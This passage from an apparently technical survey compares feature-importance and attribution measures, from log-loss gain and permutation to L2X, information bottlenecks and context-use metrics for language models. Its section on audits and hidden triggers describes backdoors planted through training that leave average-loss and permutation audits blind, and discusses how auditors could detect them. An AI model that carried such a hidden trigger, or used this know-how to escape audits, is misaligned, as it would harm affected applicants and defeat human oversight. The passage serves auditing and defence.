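No model can gain more than this from T, however badly it predicts, because the restricted prediction is a weighted average of the predictions with T on and T off. It gives the true label at least 0.001 times the probability the model gives it with T on, and at least 0.999 times the probability with T off. So learning that T is on can lower the log loss by at most 9.97 bits, and learning that it is off by at most 0.0014 bits.

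For comparison, X1 contributes 0.531 bits. A bank that ranked its model's features by gain would probably never look at one that contributes 0.011 bits, even though T could reverse 1,000 decisions among a million applicants. Ranking by output information instead doesn't help, because it has the same upper limit. Looking at the largest changes in individual predictions is better, provided the test data include cases with the trigger on.

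### Help and harm that cancel

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease that half the patients have, using a single test that is right 90% of the time. It gives probability 0.9 to whatever the test indicates. One clinic has 79% of the patients and records their results correctly. A second clinic has the other 21% and swaps positive and negative results when recording them.

The test gives a gain of 0.531 bits at the first clinic and −2.005 bits at the second. The average gain is nearly zero, at −0.002 bits, even though changing a patient's recorded result always switches the prediction between 0.1 and 0.9. Overconfidence can also bring the average gain close to zero within a single clinic, when a few mistakes with very high log-loss offset many small improvements.

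Calculating the gain separately for each clinic would reveal the problem. But it is hard to know which groups to compare, since the same cancellation could occur between age groups or between weekday and weekend patients.

The table compares several measures, in bits, on examples of all four kinds. In every row, the model's output depends on the feature. The trigger example is a coin model that gives the true probabilities for data in which T reverses what X1 indicates on one flip in 1,000. Output information here means the version with independently drawn values.

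| Feature | Log-loss contribution, conditional filling-in | Log-loss contribution, marginal filling-in | Rise after permutation | Output information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3, which only sets the confidence | −0.126 | −0.126 | 0 | 0.078 |
| X1, when its copy X2 is known | 0 | 0.531 | 1.268 | 0.531 |
| T, the rare trigger | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 |
| The test recorded backwards at one clinic | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.735 | 0.531 |

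Output information is the only measure that is positive in every row, but for the trigger it is so small that an analyst would need a very large sample to detect it.

### Tests on models with known reliance

Researchers can also check importance measures on models known to rely on particular features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes a method that Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. They plant words in the training data that reveal the label, confirm that the trained model uses them, and then test whether an explanation method ranks those words near the top. The survey contrasts this with asking people to mark the words that justify a label, since people don't know which words the model used.

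Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model. They test for the second kind, even when the model has learned something false. Their framework extends an earlier one built on artificial pictures of birds, in which researchers can remove a wing or a beak cleanly and record how much the model's output changes. Removing a part from a real photograph leaves a hole or an artificial patch, which may also affect the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the idea to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine widely used explanation methods they tested.

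Removing one part at a time has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores. If a model can recognise a bird from either its wings or its beak alone, both would appear irrelevant.

*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs data sets with models whose formulas are known, so its reference answers require no training. It calculates each feature's correct score relative to a baseline input. The formula shows whether a model uses a feature, but the score for how much it uses the feature depends partly on the baseline.

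These tests concern explanations of single predictions, so they don't directly show how well log-loss gain tracks reliance. The planted-word method would be easy to adapt by planting words that predict the label in the training data but not in the test data. Using these words would worsen the model's test predictions, so their log-loss contribution should be negative, as X3's is, even though the experimenter knows that the model relies on them.

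### The defence that importance means predictive power

Covert and colleagues answer much of this well. They acknowledge that importance has many interpretations, and they choose to call a feature important if its absence degrades the model's performance. By this definition, X3's negative score is correct. They treat sensitivity as a different problem, and they note that it may sometimes be desirable to credit a feature the model doesn't use.

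*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) explicitly uses loss-based scores to study the process that generated the data rather than any particular model. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes more generally that what Shapley values measure depends on the quantity being divided among the features.

The defence holds for the definition but not for all of the wording around it. The SAGE paper's introduction describes its subject as "how much models rely on each feature overall", and later passages refer to a model's dependence on each feature. A reader of only these parts could easily mistake a SAGE value for a measure of reliance.

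Predictive power is the right thing to measure when looking for corrupted inputs. If someone reverses the coding of X1, its log-loss gain falls from 0.531 to −2.005 bits, which identifies the damaged column. A measure that doesn't use labels would miss the fault. X1's output information, for example, stays at 0.531 bits because the model still responds to X1 just as strongly.

Log-loss gain is also the right thing to measure when deciding which data to collect, because how an old model uses its inputs doesn't matter for that decision. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* gives an example in which the product of two features determines the outcome, and a third feature is a noisy stand-in for one of them. The Shapley value gives the stand-in some credit. According to the paper, this isn't an error, because the stand-in helps when the feature it resembles is missing.

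The same paper treats any gap between a feature's importance in a fitted model and its importance in the population as "model error". That is correct for someone studying the population, but for an auditor the gap may be the main finding, because it can show that the model uses a feature in ways the facts don't justify.

### Audits and hidden triggers

Suppose a bank may not use ethnic group to decide on loans. Applicants in two equally large groups each have a 70% chance of repaying, but the bank's model gives everyone in one group 75% and everyone in the other 65%. If the bank lends only to people whose predicted chance is at least 70%, it accepts everyone in the first group and rejects everyone in the second.

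The group's log-loss contribution is −0.009 bits. Shuffling the group column doesn't change the expected log loss, because the groups don't differ in repayment. Output information is only 0.009 bits, because the predicted probabilities are close together and the measure doesn't depend on the decision threshold between them. An audit based on any of these numbers could easily clear a model that decides every application by ethnic group.

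A better audit changes each applicant's group entry, keeps everything else the same, and counts how many decisions change. Here, every decision would change. This test needs no labels and produces a count that a court can understand. However, it requires access to the model, which Fisher and colleagues lacked for COMPAS. It also covers only direct use of the entry, so an auditor worried that postcodes act as a proxy for ethnic group has to examine those separately.

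Hidden triggers are harder to detect. Someone who tampers with a model's training can teach it to behave normally unless an input contains a particular phrase or pattern. If the trigger never appears in the test data, its log-loss gain is exactly zero. Output information also misses it, as do marginal filling-in and permutation, which only rearrange values already in the data. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can insert it and compare the outputs. Otherwise, the auditor has to search through possible inputs, and a precise estimate of average log loss doesn't help with that.

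## Learning which inputs, or how many bits of them, a prediction needs

An average over all cases can hide a feature that matters in only a few of them. Choosing the important features separately for each case avoids this. For example, one film review may be negative because of the word "boring" and another because of "mess". Trying every subset of words for every review would take far too long, so some researchers train a neural network to choose the words, with cross-entropy as the training objective. Others keep every feature but add noise to each one, and measure how many bits of information about the features the prediction needs.

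### Choosing k features for each case

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a method called L2X. A network called the selector reads the whole input and picks a set S of k features, where the analyst chooses k. The aim is to make the selected features as informative as possible about a label Y drawn from the probabilities of the model being explained:

$$\max_{\text{selector}} \; I(X_S; Y)$$

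This is a kind of output information. To estimate it, L2X trains another network, the predictor, to predict Y from the selected features, with zeros in place of the rest. Barber and Agakov's bound then gives

$$I(X_S; Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid X_S)\big]$$

where q is the predictor. The selector can't change H(Y), so training the two networks together to maximise the mean log-likelihood raises the bound.

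Training by gradients requires the loss to change smoothly, but a feature is either kept or dropped. L2X replaces the hard choice during training with a soft one, called the Gumbel-softmax trick:

1. The selector gives each feature i a probability p_i of being chosen.
2. Add a random number G_i, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each log p_i. Keeping the feature with the largest sum would be an exact random draw from the selector's probabilities.
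3. Instead of keeping only the largest, turn the sums into weights with a softmax at a low temperature τ:

$$C_i = \frac{\exp\{(\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j \exp\{(\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k sets of weights, and give each feature the largest of its k weights.
5. Multiply each feature by its weight and pass the results to the predictor.

Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.1. A feature whose sum is 0.5 above the runner-up's then gets 148 times the runner-up's weight, so the choice is nearly all-or-nothing but still has a gradient. After training, L2X drops the randomness and keeps the k features with the highest scores. Explaining a new case takes one pass through the selector, while some Shapley-based methods need thousands of model runs.

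In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues explained a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X kept ten. When the original network received only those ten words, it gave the same label as for the full review about 91% of the time. Crowd workers who saw the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly above the 83.3% accuracy that the paper cites for people who read whole reviews. (Reviews whose ten words seemed neutral counted in neither class, which may flatter the result.)

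### When the choice itself gives away the answer

The selector receives the whole input, so its choice of features can carry information that their values don't. Suppose we add another unrelated fair coin, X4, to the running example and let the selector keep one feature. If it always keeps X1, the predictor's gain is 0.531 bits. The selector could instead keep X3 whenever X1 indicates heads and X4 whenever X1 indicates tails. The predictor would learn to give heads a probability of 0.9 when it receives X3 and 0.1 when it receives X4, whatever their values. Its gain would again be 0.531 bits, although both coins are unrelated to the label and the model.

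The bound on mutual information still holds because the identity of the kept feature carries 0.531 bits, though someone reading the explanation would expect different information. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example in which a selector keeps the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Anyone who knows this code can diagnose pneumonia from which of these irrelevant features was kept.

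Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each case, the features that give the lowest expected log loss. Their proof treats the probability of the label given the selected values as fixed. In training, however, the predictor adapts to the selector, so the two networks can develop a code.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained L2X to keep a single pixel from each handwritten digit in MNIST, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8, but L2X can encode the digit in its choice among the 784 pixel positions. The paper also proves a result about methods that train the selector and predictor together and penalize each feature kept. If the input determines the label, and there are at least as many features as possible labels, the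 best solution keeps at most one feature per case.

These methods also tend to leave out features that determine which other features matter. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. A selector limited to one feature can keep a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The predictor gets 0.531 bits, which is all the information the three coins carry about the label, and c never appears in the explanation. Always keeping a would give only 0.119 bits, so the objective strongly favours hiding c. Jethani and colleagues suggest that troponin, a blood test for heart injury, could play the role of c in patients with chest pain. An abnormal result makes heart imaging informative about the risk of death, while after a normal one a chest X-ray may be more useful.

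### Scoring with randomly masked inputs

The remedy Jethani and colleagues propose is to train the predictor without the selector. In EVAL-X, each feature has a one-half chance of being masked, regardless of the input, and the predictor learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid X_R)\big]$$

where R is the random set of features left visible. This works like the surrogates trained on masked inputs described earlier. Since the masks are random, the positions of the visible features carry no information about the label, and the predictor has to learn from their values. In the coin example, it gives each label a probability of 0.5 when it sees only X3 or only X4, so the coded selection has a gain of zero, while keeping X1 still has a gain of 0.531 bits.

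REAL-X, the matching explanation method, trains a selector to maximise the log-likelihood under such a predictor, minus a penalty for each feature kept. The table shows MNIST accuracy with each method's own predictor and with EVAL-X. INVASE is an earlier method that trains the selector and predictor together, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that does the same.

| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
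|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because their optimisation is otherwise the same. L2X's 11.4% is harder to interpret. Random masks leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible and almost never fewer than 300, so the EVAL-X predictor had practically no training on single pixels. Always guessing the most common digit would give the same score as L2X. One pixel can't support 96% accuracy, so the conclusion about L2X stands, but I wouldn't trust EVAL-X to rank very small selections from a large input. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X's scores were similar to those of separate models trained on each subset, but it is impossible to check this for all the subsets of 784 pixels.

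Two radiologists also ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X's selections are useful to doctors, but weaker evidence about what a classifier uses.

### Encoding that random masks miss

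Under Puli and colleagues' definition, an explanation encodes if learning that the selector chose its features changes the probability of the label for someone who already knows those features' values. In the three-coin example, someone who knows only the value of a would give the label a 0.7 chance of matching it. Learning that the selector chose a tells them that c is 1, which raises the chance to 0.9.

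They measure encoding by the conditional mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the values shown. The table shows this for the three coins, with all amounts in bits.

| Features kept | Gain, predictor trained with the selector | Gain, EVAL-X | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0 |
| a if c is 1, otherwise b | 0.531 | 0.363 | 0.147 |
| c, plus a if c is 1, otherwise b | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |

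EVAL-X gives its highest score to the explanation that includes c, and Puli and colleagues prove that its highest-scoring explanation never encodes. But if the analyst allows only one feature, that explanation isn't available, and EVAL-X gives a higher score to the selection that hides c than to the one that always shows a. REAL-X has the same weakness. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always kept the animal that set the label and never the coloured patch.

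Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a multiple of the encoding from the EVAL-X score. They used a multiple of 20, which would lower the score in the middle row of the table from 0.363 to −2.57 bits. An explanation that doesn't encode can't score below zero, so a negative score suggests encoding. They prove that, for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough multiple gives the non-encoding one the higher score. But the multiple needed can differ from pair to pair, and it could be very large when there is little encoding. Measuring the encoding also requires a good estimate of the conditional probabilities, and a large multiple magnifies any error in the measurement.

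Language models can produce encoding explanations too. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews and asked it to judge the sentiment toward the film and list every word it had used. Each review had one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the adjectives. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

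Human readers wouldn't necessarily notice this. Suppose a review calls the film "not great" and also mentions the writer's "terrible" day. A selector could use "not great" to detect that the review is negative, then keep "terrible" because it is a clearer sign of a negative review. Crowd workers would infer the correct sentiment even though "terrible" doesn't describe the film, so L2X's good results with crowd workers don't rule out encoding. A practical check is to raise k and see whether the EVAL-X score keeps improving, since a score well below that of the full input suggests that the explanation is missing something.

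### Adding noise and counting bits

Feature selection keeps all of a feature or none of it, but a model may need only part of the information in a measurement. For example, a prediction might depend on whether a patient is old or young, but not on the exact age. Adding noise to a feature lets only part of its information through, and we can calculate how much.

Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with variance S, and we add independent bell-curve noise with variance N. The information that the noisy version carries about the original is

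$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

The entropy of a bell curve is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. The noisy feature has variance S + N, and once the original value is known, only the noise, with variance N, remains uncertain. Subtracting the two entropies gives the formula. The feature passes 1 bit at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, and 2 bits at a ratio of 15. Features with other distributions pass less for the same variance, and a coin flip can never pass more than 1 bit.

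Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, apply this to image classifiers that are already trained. Their method, information-bottleneck attribution, replaces each activation R in an intermediate layer with

$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\varepsilon$$

where ε is noise with the same mean and variance as R. When λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and when λ is 0, only noise passes. The signal-to-noise ratio is λ²/(1 − λ)², so a λ of 0.634 gives a ratio of 3. For each image, the method leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts λ at every location to minimise

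$$\text{cross-entropy} + \beta \times \text{information passed}$$

A higher β penalizes each bit more heavily. The exact amount of information depends on the distribution of Z over all images, which is unknown, so Schulz and colleagues instead calculate how far Z's distribution for this image diverges from a normal distribution with R's mean and variance. Averaged over images, this divergence is never less than the true information. For example, when λ is 0.634, a normally distributed activation passes 1 bit, and the average divergence is 1.12 bits. Summing the divergences at each location gives a heatmap in bits per pixel.

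Schulz and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 11,849 photographs in which a box marked an object covering less than a third of the image. For a box of n pixels, they counted how many of the n highest-scoring pixels fell inside. With the ResNet-50 network, the share was 62%, compared with 47% for the best of the other methods and 17% for random scores. This shows that the heatmaps find objects, but the network may rely on something else in the image. They point out that a network might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, and a correct heatmap would then highlight the tracks. In a separate test, they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the network. On ResNet-50, their method and the best alternative scored almost the same.

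The network doesn't need an area that scores zero to make the prediction, because it still succeeded when noise replaced that area. But it may use the area when there is no noise. If a photograph shows two monkeys, the method may remove one because the other is enough, just as leave-one-out scores miss duplicated features. The bits also depend on β, so a heatmap doesn't describe a fixed property of the network.

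Another concern is that the network was never trained on such noise. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) raises this concern about all bottlenecks inserted into already trained models. Permutation has the same problem when it creates impossible cases. Matching the mean and variance of each activation helps, but independent noise still breaks the correlations between activations.

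### A noisy channel for every feature

The distributed information bottleneck builds the noise into training. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, adapted it for interpretation from work on compressing several sources of data separately. Each feature X_i has its own small network, which turns its value into a bell curve with a particular centre and spread. A random draw U_i from that curve goes to the predictor. All the networks train together to minimise

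$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y \mid U_1, \dots, U_d)\big] + \beta \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(U_i \mid X_i) \,\|\, r(U_i))\big]$$

where r is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If a feature's network produces the standard curve for every value, the draw carries no information and costs nothing. Otherwise, the average divergence is an upper bound on the information passed. The noise comes before any features interact, so each bit has a known source, while the predictor can still combine them in any way. Training starts with β near zero and raises it gradually until no information gets through, so one run produces a whole series of models, from the most detailed to the crudest.

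Murphy and Bassett (2023), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, tested this on a logic circuit with ten random binary inputs and one binary output. They plotted the information the model read from the inputs against the information it gained about the output, and their estimates of the amount read were accurate to about 0.01 bits. When the model could read only about one bit, it took that bit from the input that passes through the fewest gates. As the limit loosened, the model added other inputs. Murphy and Bassett compared the results with all 1,024 subsets of the inputs and found that a single training run had identified most of the subsets that were the most informative for their size.

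Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, used the method to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 12 features. Because the number of rentals is a numeric target, they used squared error instead of log loss. With two bits in total, the model mostly distinguished commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. With four bits, it also distinguished working days from other days and morning from evening commutes, and it performed about as well as a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. Permuting the hour would have given it a single score, without showing which differences between hours mattered.

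Murphy and Bassett warn that these results are easy to over-interpret. The results show which values of a feature the model distinguishes, but not how changing the value would change the prediction. They also describe a model trained to limit the information it takes from its inputs, which may differ from a model already in use.

### Bits read and bits gained

Both noise methods penalize the number of bits that a model reads from its inputs, which can be very different from the number it gains about the label. In the running example, reading X1 in full takes 1 bit but gains only 0.531 bits about the label. For 1,000 patients, a column of patient numbers takes about 10 bits to read and may gain nothing about the label.

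The gain can't exceed the number of bits read, by the data processing inequality, and it doesn't rise in proportion to that number. If a noisy channel passes X1 with an 11% chance of flipping it, the model reads half a bit and gains 0.303 bits. Reading the other half adds only 0.228 bits. No reading of X1 gains more than 0.64 bits per bit read, so if β is above 0.64, the best policy under the exact objective is to ignore X1. An informative feature can therefore score zero when β is high.

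Because X1 and X2 are copies, reading both in full would take 2 bits for the same gain of 0.531 as reading one. A trained bottleneck should therefore drop one of them at random. This works for finding a small set of sufficient features, but the feature it keeps may not be the one that an existing model uses.

A model can read more bits from its inputs than it gains about the label. Schulz and colleagues report up to 3 bits per pixel for the monkeys' faces in one photograph. Four pixels at 3 bits each total 12 bits, but a label with 1,000 equally common classes has an entropy of only about 10. This is possible because the scores count bits read, and many pixels repeat the same information. Murphy and Bassett used 100 measurements of particle density to predict whether a region of simulated glass was about to rearrange. In glass that had cooled gradually, reading one bit gave 71.8% accuracy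 and reading twenty gave 91.3%, although a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit. The relevant information was spread thinly over many measurements, which is useful for a physicist to know and which the gain alone would not show.

### Bottlenecks since 2025

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) criticises the randomness of bottleneck explanations for models that match images with text. The method draws random noise while searching for an explanation, so two runs can highlight different areas for the same input. Schulz and colleagues had noticed small variations of this kind in their own heatmaps.

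Image-text models often have no label, so the caption takes its place. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, show that the usual objective rewards keeping any part of the image that helps predict the caption, even if the image and caption don't belong together and the connection is accidental. The method then highlights part of a picture to explain a caption about something else. They cite evidence that over half of the clips and captions in some large video collections don't match. Their version estimates how reliable each pair is and gives the prediction term less weight when reliability is low. A mismatched pair can therefore get an almost empty heatmap, which is correct for a measure of information.

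Murphy moved the noisy channels inside a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them through components called attention heads. Each of the 36 heads had its own channel, and training penalized the information each channel passed. The network classified 69.2% of images correctly among 100 categories with no communication between patches, compared with 78.2% for the unmodified network. Allowing about 1.4 bits for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and allowing about 1.4 bits per patch added roughly two more. Most of the network's accuracy thus came from patches processed separately, which an analysis of the unmodified network's attention might easily have missed.

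*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) uses noise on models that are already trained, without searching for the best amount. Its method, Reveal-IG, starts with random values for every feature, then gradually narrows each feature's distribution around its actual value. It divides the resulting change in the model's average output among the features, so their shares are in units of that output, not bits. If it revealed each feature in a single step and averaged over all the orders, it would give Shapley values with marginal filling-in. Reveal-IG draws the features independently, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as marginal filling-in. On 1,000 photographs and two networks, it came first or second on every reported measure.

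## How much large models use their context and their images

Large language models can read thousands of words before predicting the next one, and some also take images. People who use these models usually ask about whole blocks of input, such as whether a translation system uses the previous sentences, or whether a chatbot uses a document supplied by a search engine or the photograph that came with the question. The block then counts as a single feature, and its log-loss gain is defined as before.

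A language model is a classifier whose label is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability it assigns to a sentence is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A sentence's log loss is therefore the sum of its tokens' log losses, so an analyst can measure how much a block contributes to predicting one word, one sentence or a whole test set.

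### Earlier sentences in translation

In the text "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb.", "it" should be translated into German as "sie", because the German word for church is feminine. A system that translates one sentence at a time can't determine this, because the second sentence doesn't show what "it" refers to.

This example comes from Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, who defined conditional cross-mutual information to measure how much translation systems use context:

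$$\mathrm{CXMI}(C \to Y \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid X, C) - \log q(Y \mid X)\big]$$

X is the sentence to translate, Y is a reference translation, C is the context and q is the system's probability. If the context raises the probability of "sie" from 0.2 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the sentence scores 2 bits.

Both terms use the same model, so differences between two training runs can't affect the result. Fernandes and colleagues trained the model with a random number of context sentences, up to four, so it learned to translate with or without context. A missing context is therefore an ordinary input for this model, unlike a missing blood pressure for the hospital model.

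In the English-to-German tests, the first sentence of context gave the largest gain. Context beyond one or two sentences added little, and extra English sentences sometimes lowered the score. A larger system first trained on 82 million sentence pairs gained more from the preceding German sentences, but almost nothing from the preceding English ones.

To check the measure, they used 12,000 examples in which the right German pronoun for "it" depends on context. For each one, they recorded whether the system ranked the right pronoun first with context but a wrong one first without it. This result had a correlation of about 0.37 with the sentence's score. On two French sets of only 200 examples each, the correlation was 0.32 for pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice. These correlations are modest, but a perfect one was unlikely because the pronoun test ignores a rise from 0.6 to 0.99 in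 the probability of the right pronoun, and the score covers every word in the sentence.

A system can also receive context and not use it. One of their designs processed the context in a separate component, and it chose the right German pronoun 42.9% of the time, about as often as a system with no context (43.0%). Randomly hiding words of the current sentence during training makes the context more valuable, and this raised accuracy to 47.6%. In a simpler design, hiding words raised both the cross-mutual information and the pronoun accuracy. This joint increase is better evidence for the measure than the correlation is, although accuracy improved only slightly for the larger pretrained systems.

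*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies the same difference to single words:

$$\log \frac{q(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, C)}{q(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}$$

where y with the subscript <i stands for the translation up to that word. The researchers scored translations of TED talks from English into 14 languages, then examined the highest-scoring words to see why context had helped. Pronouns and levels of politeness turned up, as expected. So did verb forms, which earlier tests had overlooked. Spanish, for example, has six past-tense forms where English has one. In Turkish, "I don't", following a sentence about people who know something, has to repeat the verb "know". Earlier researchers had to decide in advance which words might need context, while this score can find them.

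### Which parts of the context matter

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, damaged the context in various ways to find out which parts of it help. They used the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and trained a new model from scratch on Wikipedia for each kind of damage. Every model predicted up to 512 tokens of intact text that followed 512 tokens of damaged text. For comparison, they also trained one model with the earlier 512 tokens intact and another without them. The ablated information is the share of the earlier text's usable information that the damage removes:

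$$\frac{L_{\text{damaged}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Each L is the held-out log loss of the model trained under that condition. A value of 0% means the damage made no difference, and 100% means it was as bad as deleting the earlier text. In the table, "mid range" covers the first 256 tokens after the damaged text and "long range" covers the next 256.

| Change to the earlier text | Removed, mid range | Removed, long range |
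|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words, keeping each group intact | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences, keeping each one intact | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the text that came before it in the same article | 55% | 69% |

The last row shows that distant text tells the model more than the topic, since the substitute text usually has the same topic. Deleting everything except the nouns removed only 20% at mid range, and deleting everything except the nouns and verbs removed 13%.

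These percentages are shares of a small total. O'Connor and Andreas found that extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4%. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss in bits, so the gain is only about 0.06 bits per token. Modest training errors can therefore shift the percentages considerably.

At long range, a model that received only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) predicted better than one that received the full text, even though deleting words can't add information. The likely cause is overfitting, since deleting the other words leaves a model less noise to fit. The full-text model's perplexity was about 11% higher on held-out text than on its training text. When O'Connor and Andreas filled the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back, long-range prediction became slightly worse, which is consistent with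 overfitting.

### Damage in training or only in testing

Earlier researchers had trained a language model on normal text and damaged the context only when testing it. When O'Connor and Andreas repeated several of their own experiments this way, the types of damage ranked differently by how much they raised the loss. Shuffling words within groups of three still raised it fairly little, but deleting whole classes of words now raised it a lot. The same deletions had raised the loss little or not at all when the models were trained on the shortened text.

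A model trained on ordinary prose can predict worse when given only the nouns, because the input is unlike its training data, even if the nouns contain nearly all the information it could have used. If a model is trained on noun-only text, that input is familiar, so its loss rises only if useful information is missing. Hooker and Mentch found the same difference between permutation and retraining with a random forest that predicted bicycle rentals.

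Retraining is the right choice for someone designing a new model who wants to know what context is worth storing. For a model already in use, damaging the context at test time is more relevant, though some of the measured effect may come from the input being unfamiliar, as when Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted single words.

Both 2021 studies used short contexts by current standards. Fernandes and colleagues gave their systems at most four extra sentences, and the models in O'Connor and Andreas's main experiments read 1,024 tokens. Few people could afford to retrain a current large model for each way of damaging the input, so most recent work changes the input to an already trained model. The drawback is that the altered inputs may be unlike the model's training data.

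### A few words that need distant text

In more recent measurements, too, models needed little context to predict most words. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on texts of up to 7,000 tokens. The context started as the last 32 tokens and was lengthened until the model ranked the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above the runner-up's. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough.

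That figure excludes every token that the model failed to predict confidently from the full text, and those tokens may well need more context. The test also requires only the top-ranked token to be right. When Vakilian and colleagues required the model's whole set of probabilities to be close to those from the full text, the model needed long contexts more often.

As with the rare trigger, an average can hide the places where distant text matters a great deal. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 to find tokens in long government reports that are easy to predict from the full document but much harder to predict from the preceding 4,096 tokens alone. These tokens make up 1.42% of the total. If distant text provided 3 bits of information about each of them and none about the rest, the average gain would be about 0.04 bits per token.

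### Documents supplied by a search

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents related to a question and adds them to the model's input. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, measure a document's usefulness by the contextual log-likelihood gain:

$$\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, Q, C) - \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, Q)$$

Q is the question, C is the document, and the y's are the tokens of the correct answer. This quantity is the conditional cross-mutual information for a single case.

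They tested it on trivia questions with three kinds of document: a correct one that contained the answer, an incorrect one in which a language model had replaced the answer with a wrong alternative, and an irrelevant one that belonged to another question. Llama 3 8B answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with no document, 88.8% with the correct one, 35.8% with the incorrect one and 57.9% with the irrelevant one.

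On average across four models, the right answer had a higher likelihood with the correct document than with the incorrect one for 84.8% of questions, and a higher likelihood than with the irrelevant one for 76.6%. The second figure is surprisingly low, since an irrelevant document contains nothing about the question, possibly because the measure scores an exact wording. A document can make a model more likely to give the right answer in a full sentence but less likely to give only the name, as the reference answer does.

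Liu and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Their ratings were higher with the correct document than with the incorrect one for only about a fifth of questions. This test counts ties as failures, so the fraction may be low partly because models gave the same round number both times. Even so, a model's stated confidence seems a poor substitute for measuring how much a document helped.

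A model can rely heavily on a document that doesn't help, as one version of the coin model did with X3. Llama relied on the incorrect documents enough to halve its accuracy, even though a document like that has a negative gain.

An analyst can measure use whether or not the answer is right by scoring the answer the model gave. *SCORE* (2026) removes each claim in the retrieved documents in turn and records how far the model's confidence in its own answer falls. Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so its logarithm is the average log-likelihood per token. The method first merges repeated claims, because two copies of the same claim would otherwise both look useless, as X1 and X2 do when an analyst removes one at a time.

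### Memory or document?

A model's memory can duplicate information in its input. If the model learned a Wikipedia article during training, it may give the right answer with or without the article in its input. The log-likelihood gain from including the article is then close to zero, whether the model took the answer from the article or from memory.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for traces of this memory inside nine models. They ran each model with and without a Wikipedia passage and recorded how the passage changed the activations in selected layers. They then used logistic regression on these changes to distinguish passages the model had probably seen in training from ones it probably hadn't. The AUC averaged 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The best scores based on the likelihood of the passage alone had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60. Changes in the model's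 output text and probabilities did no better, averaging 0.58.

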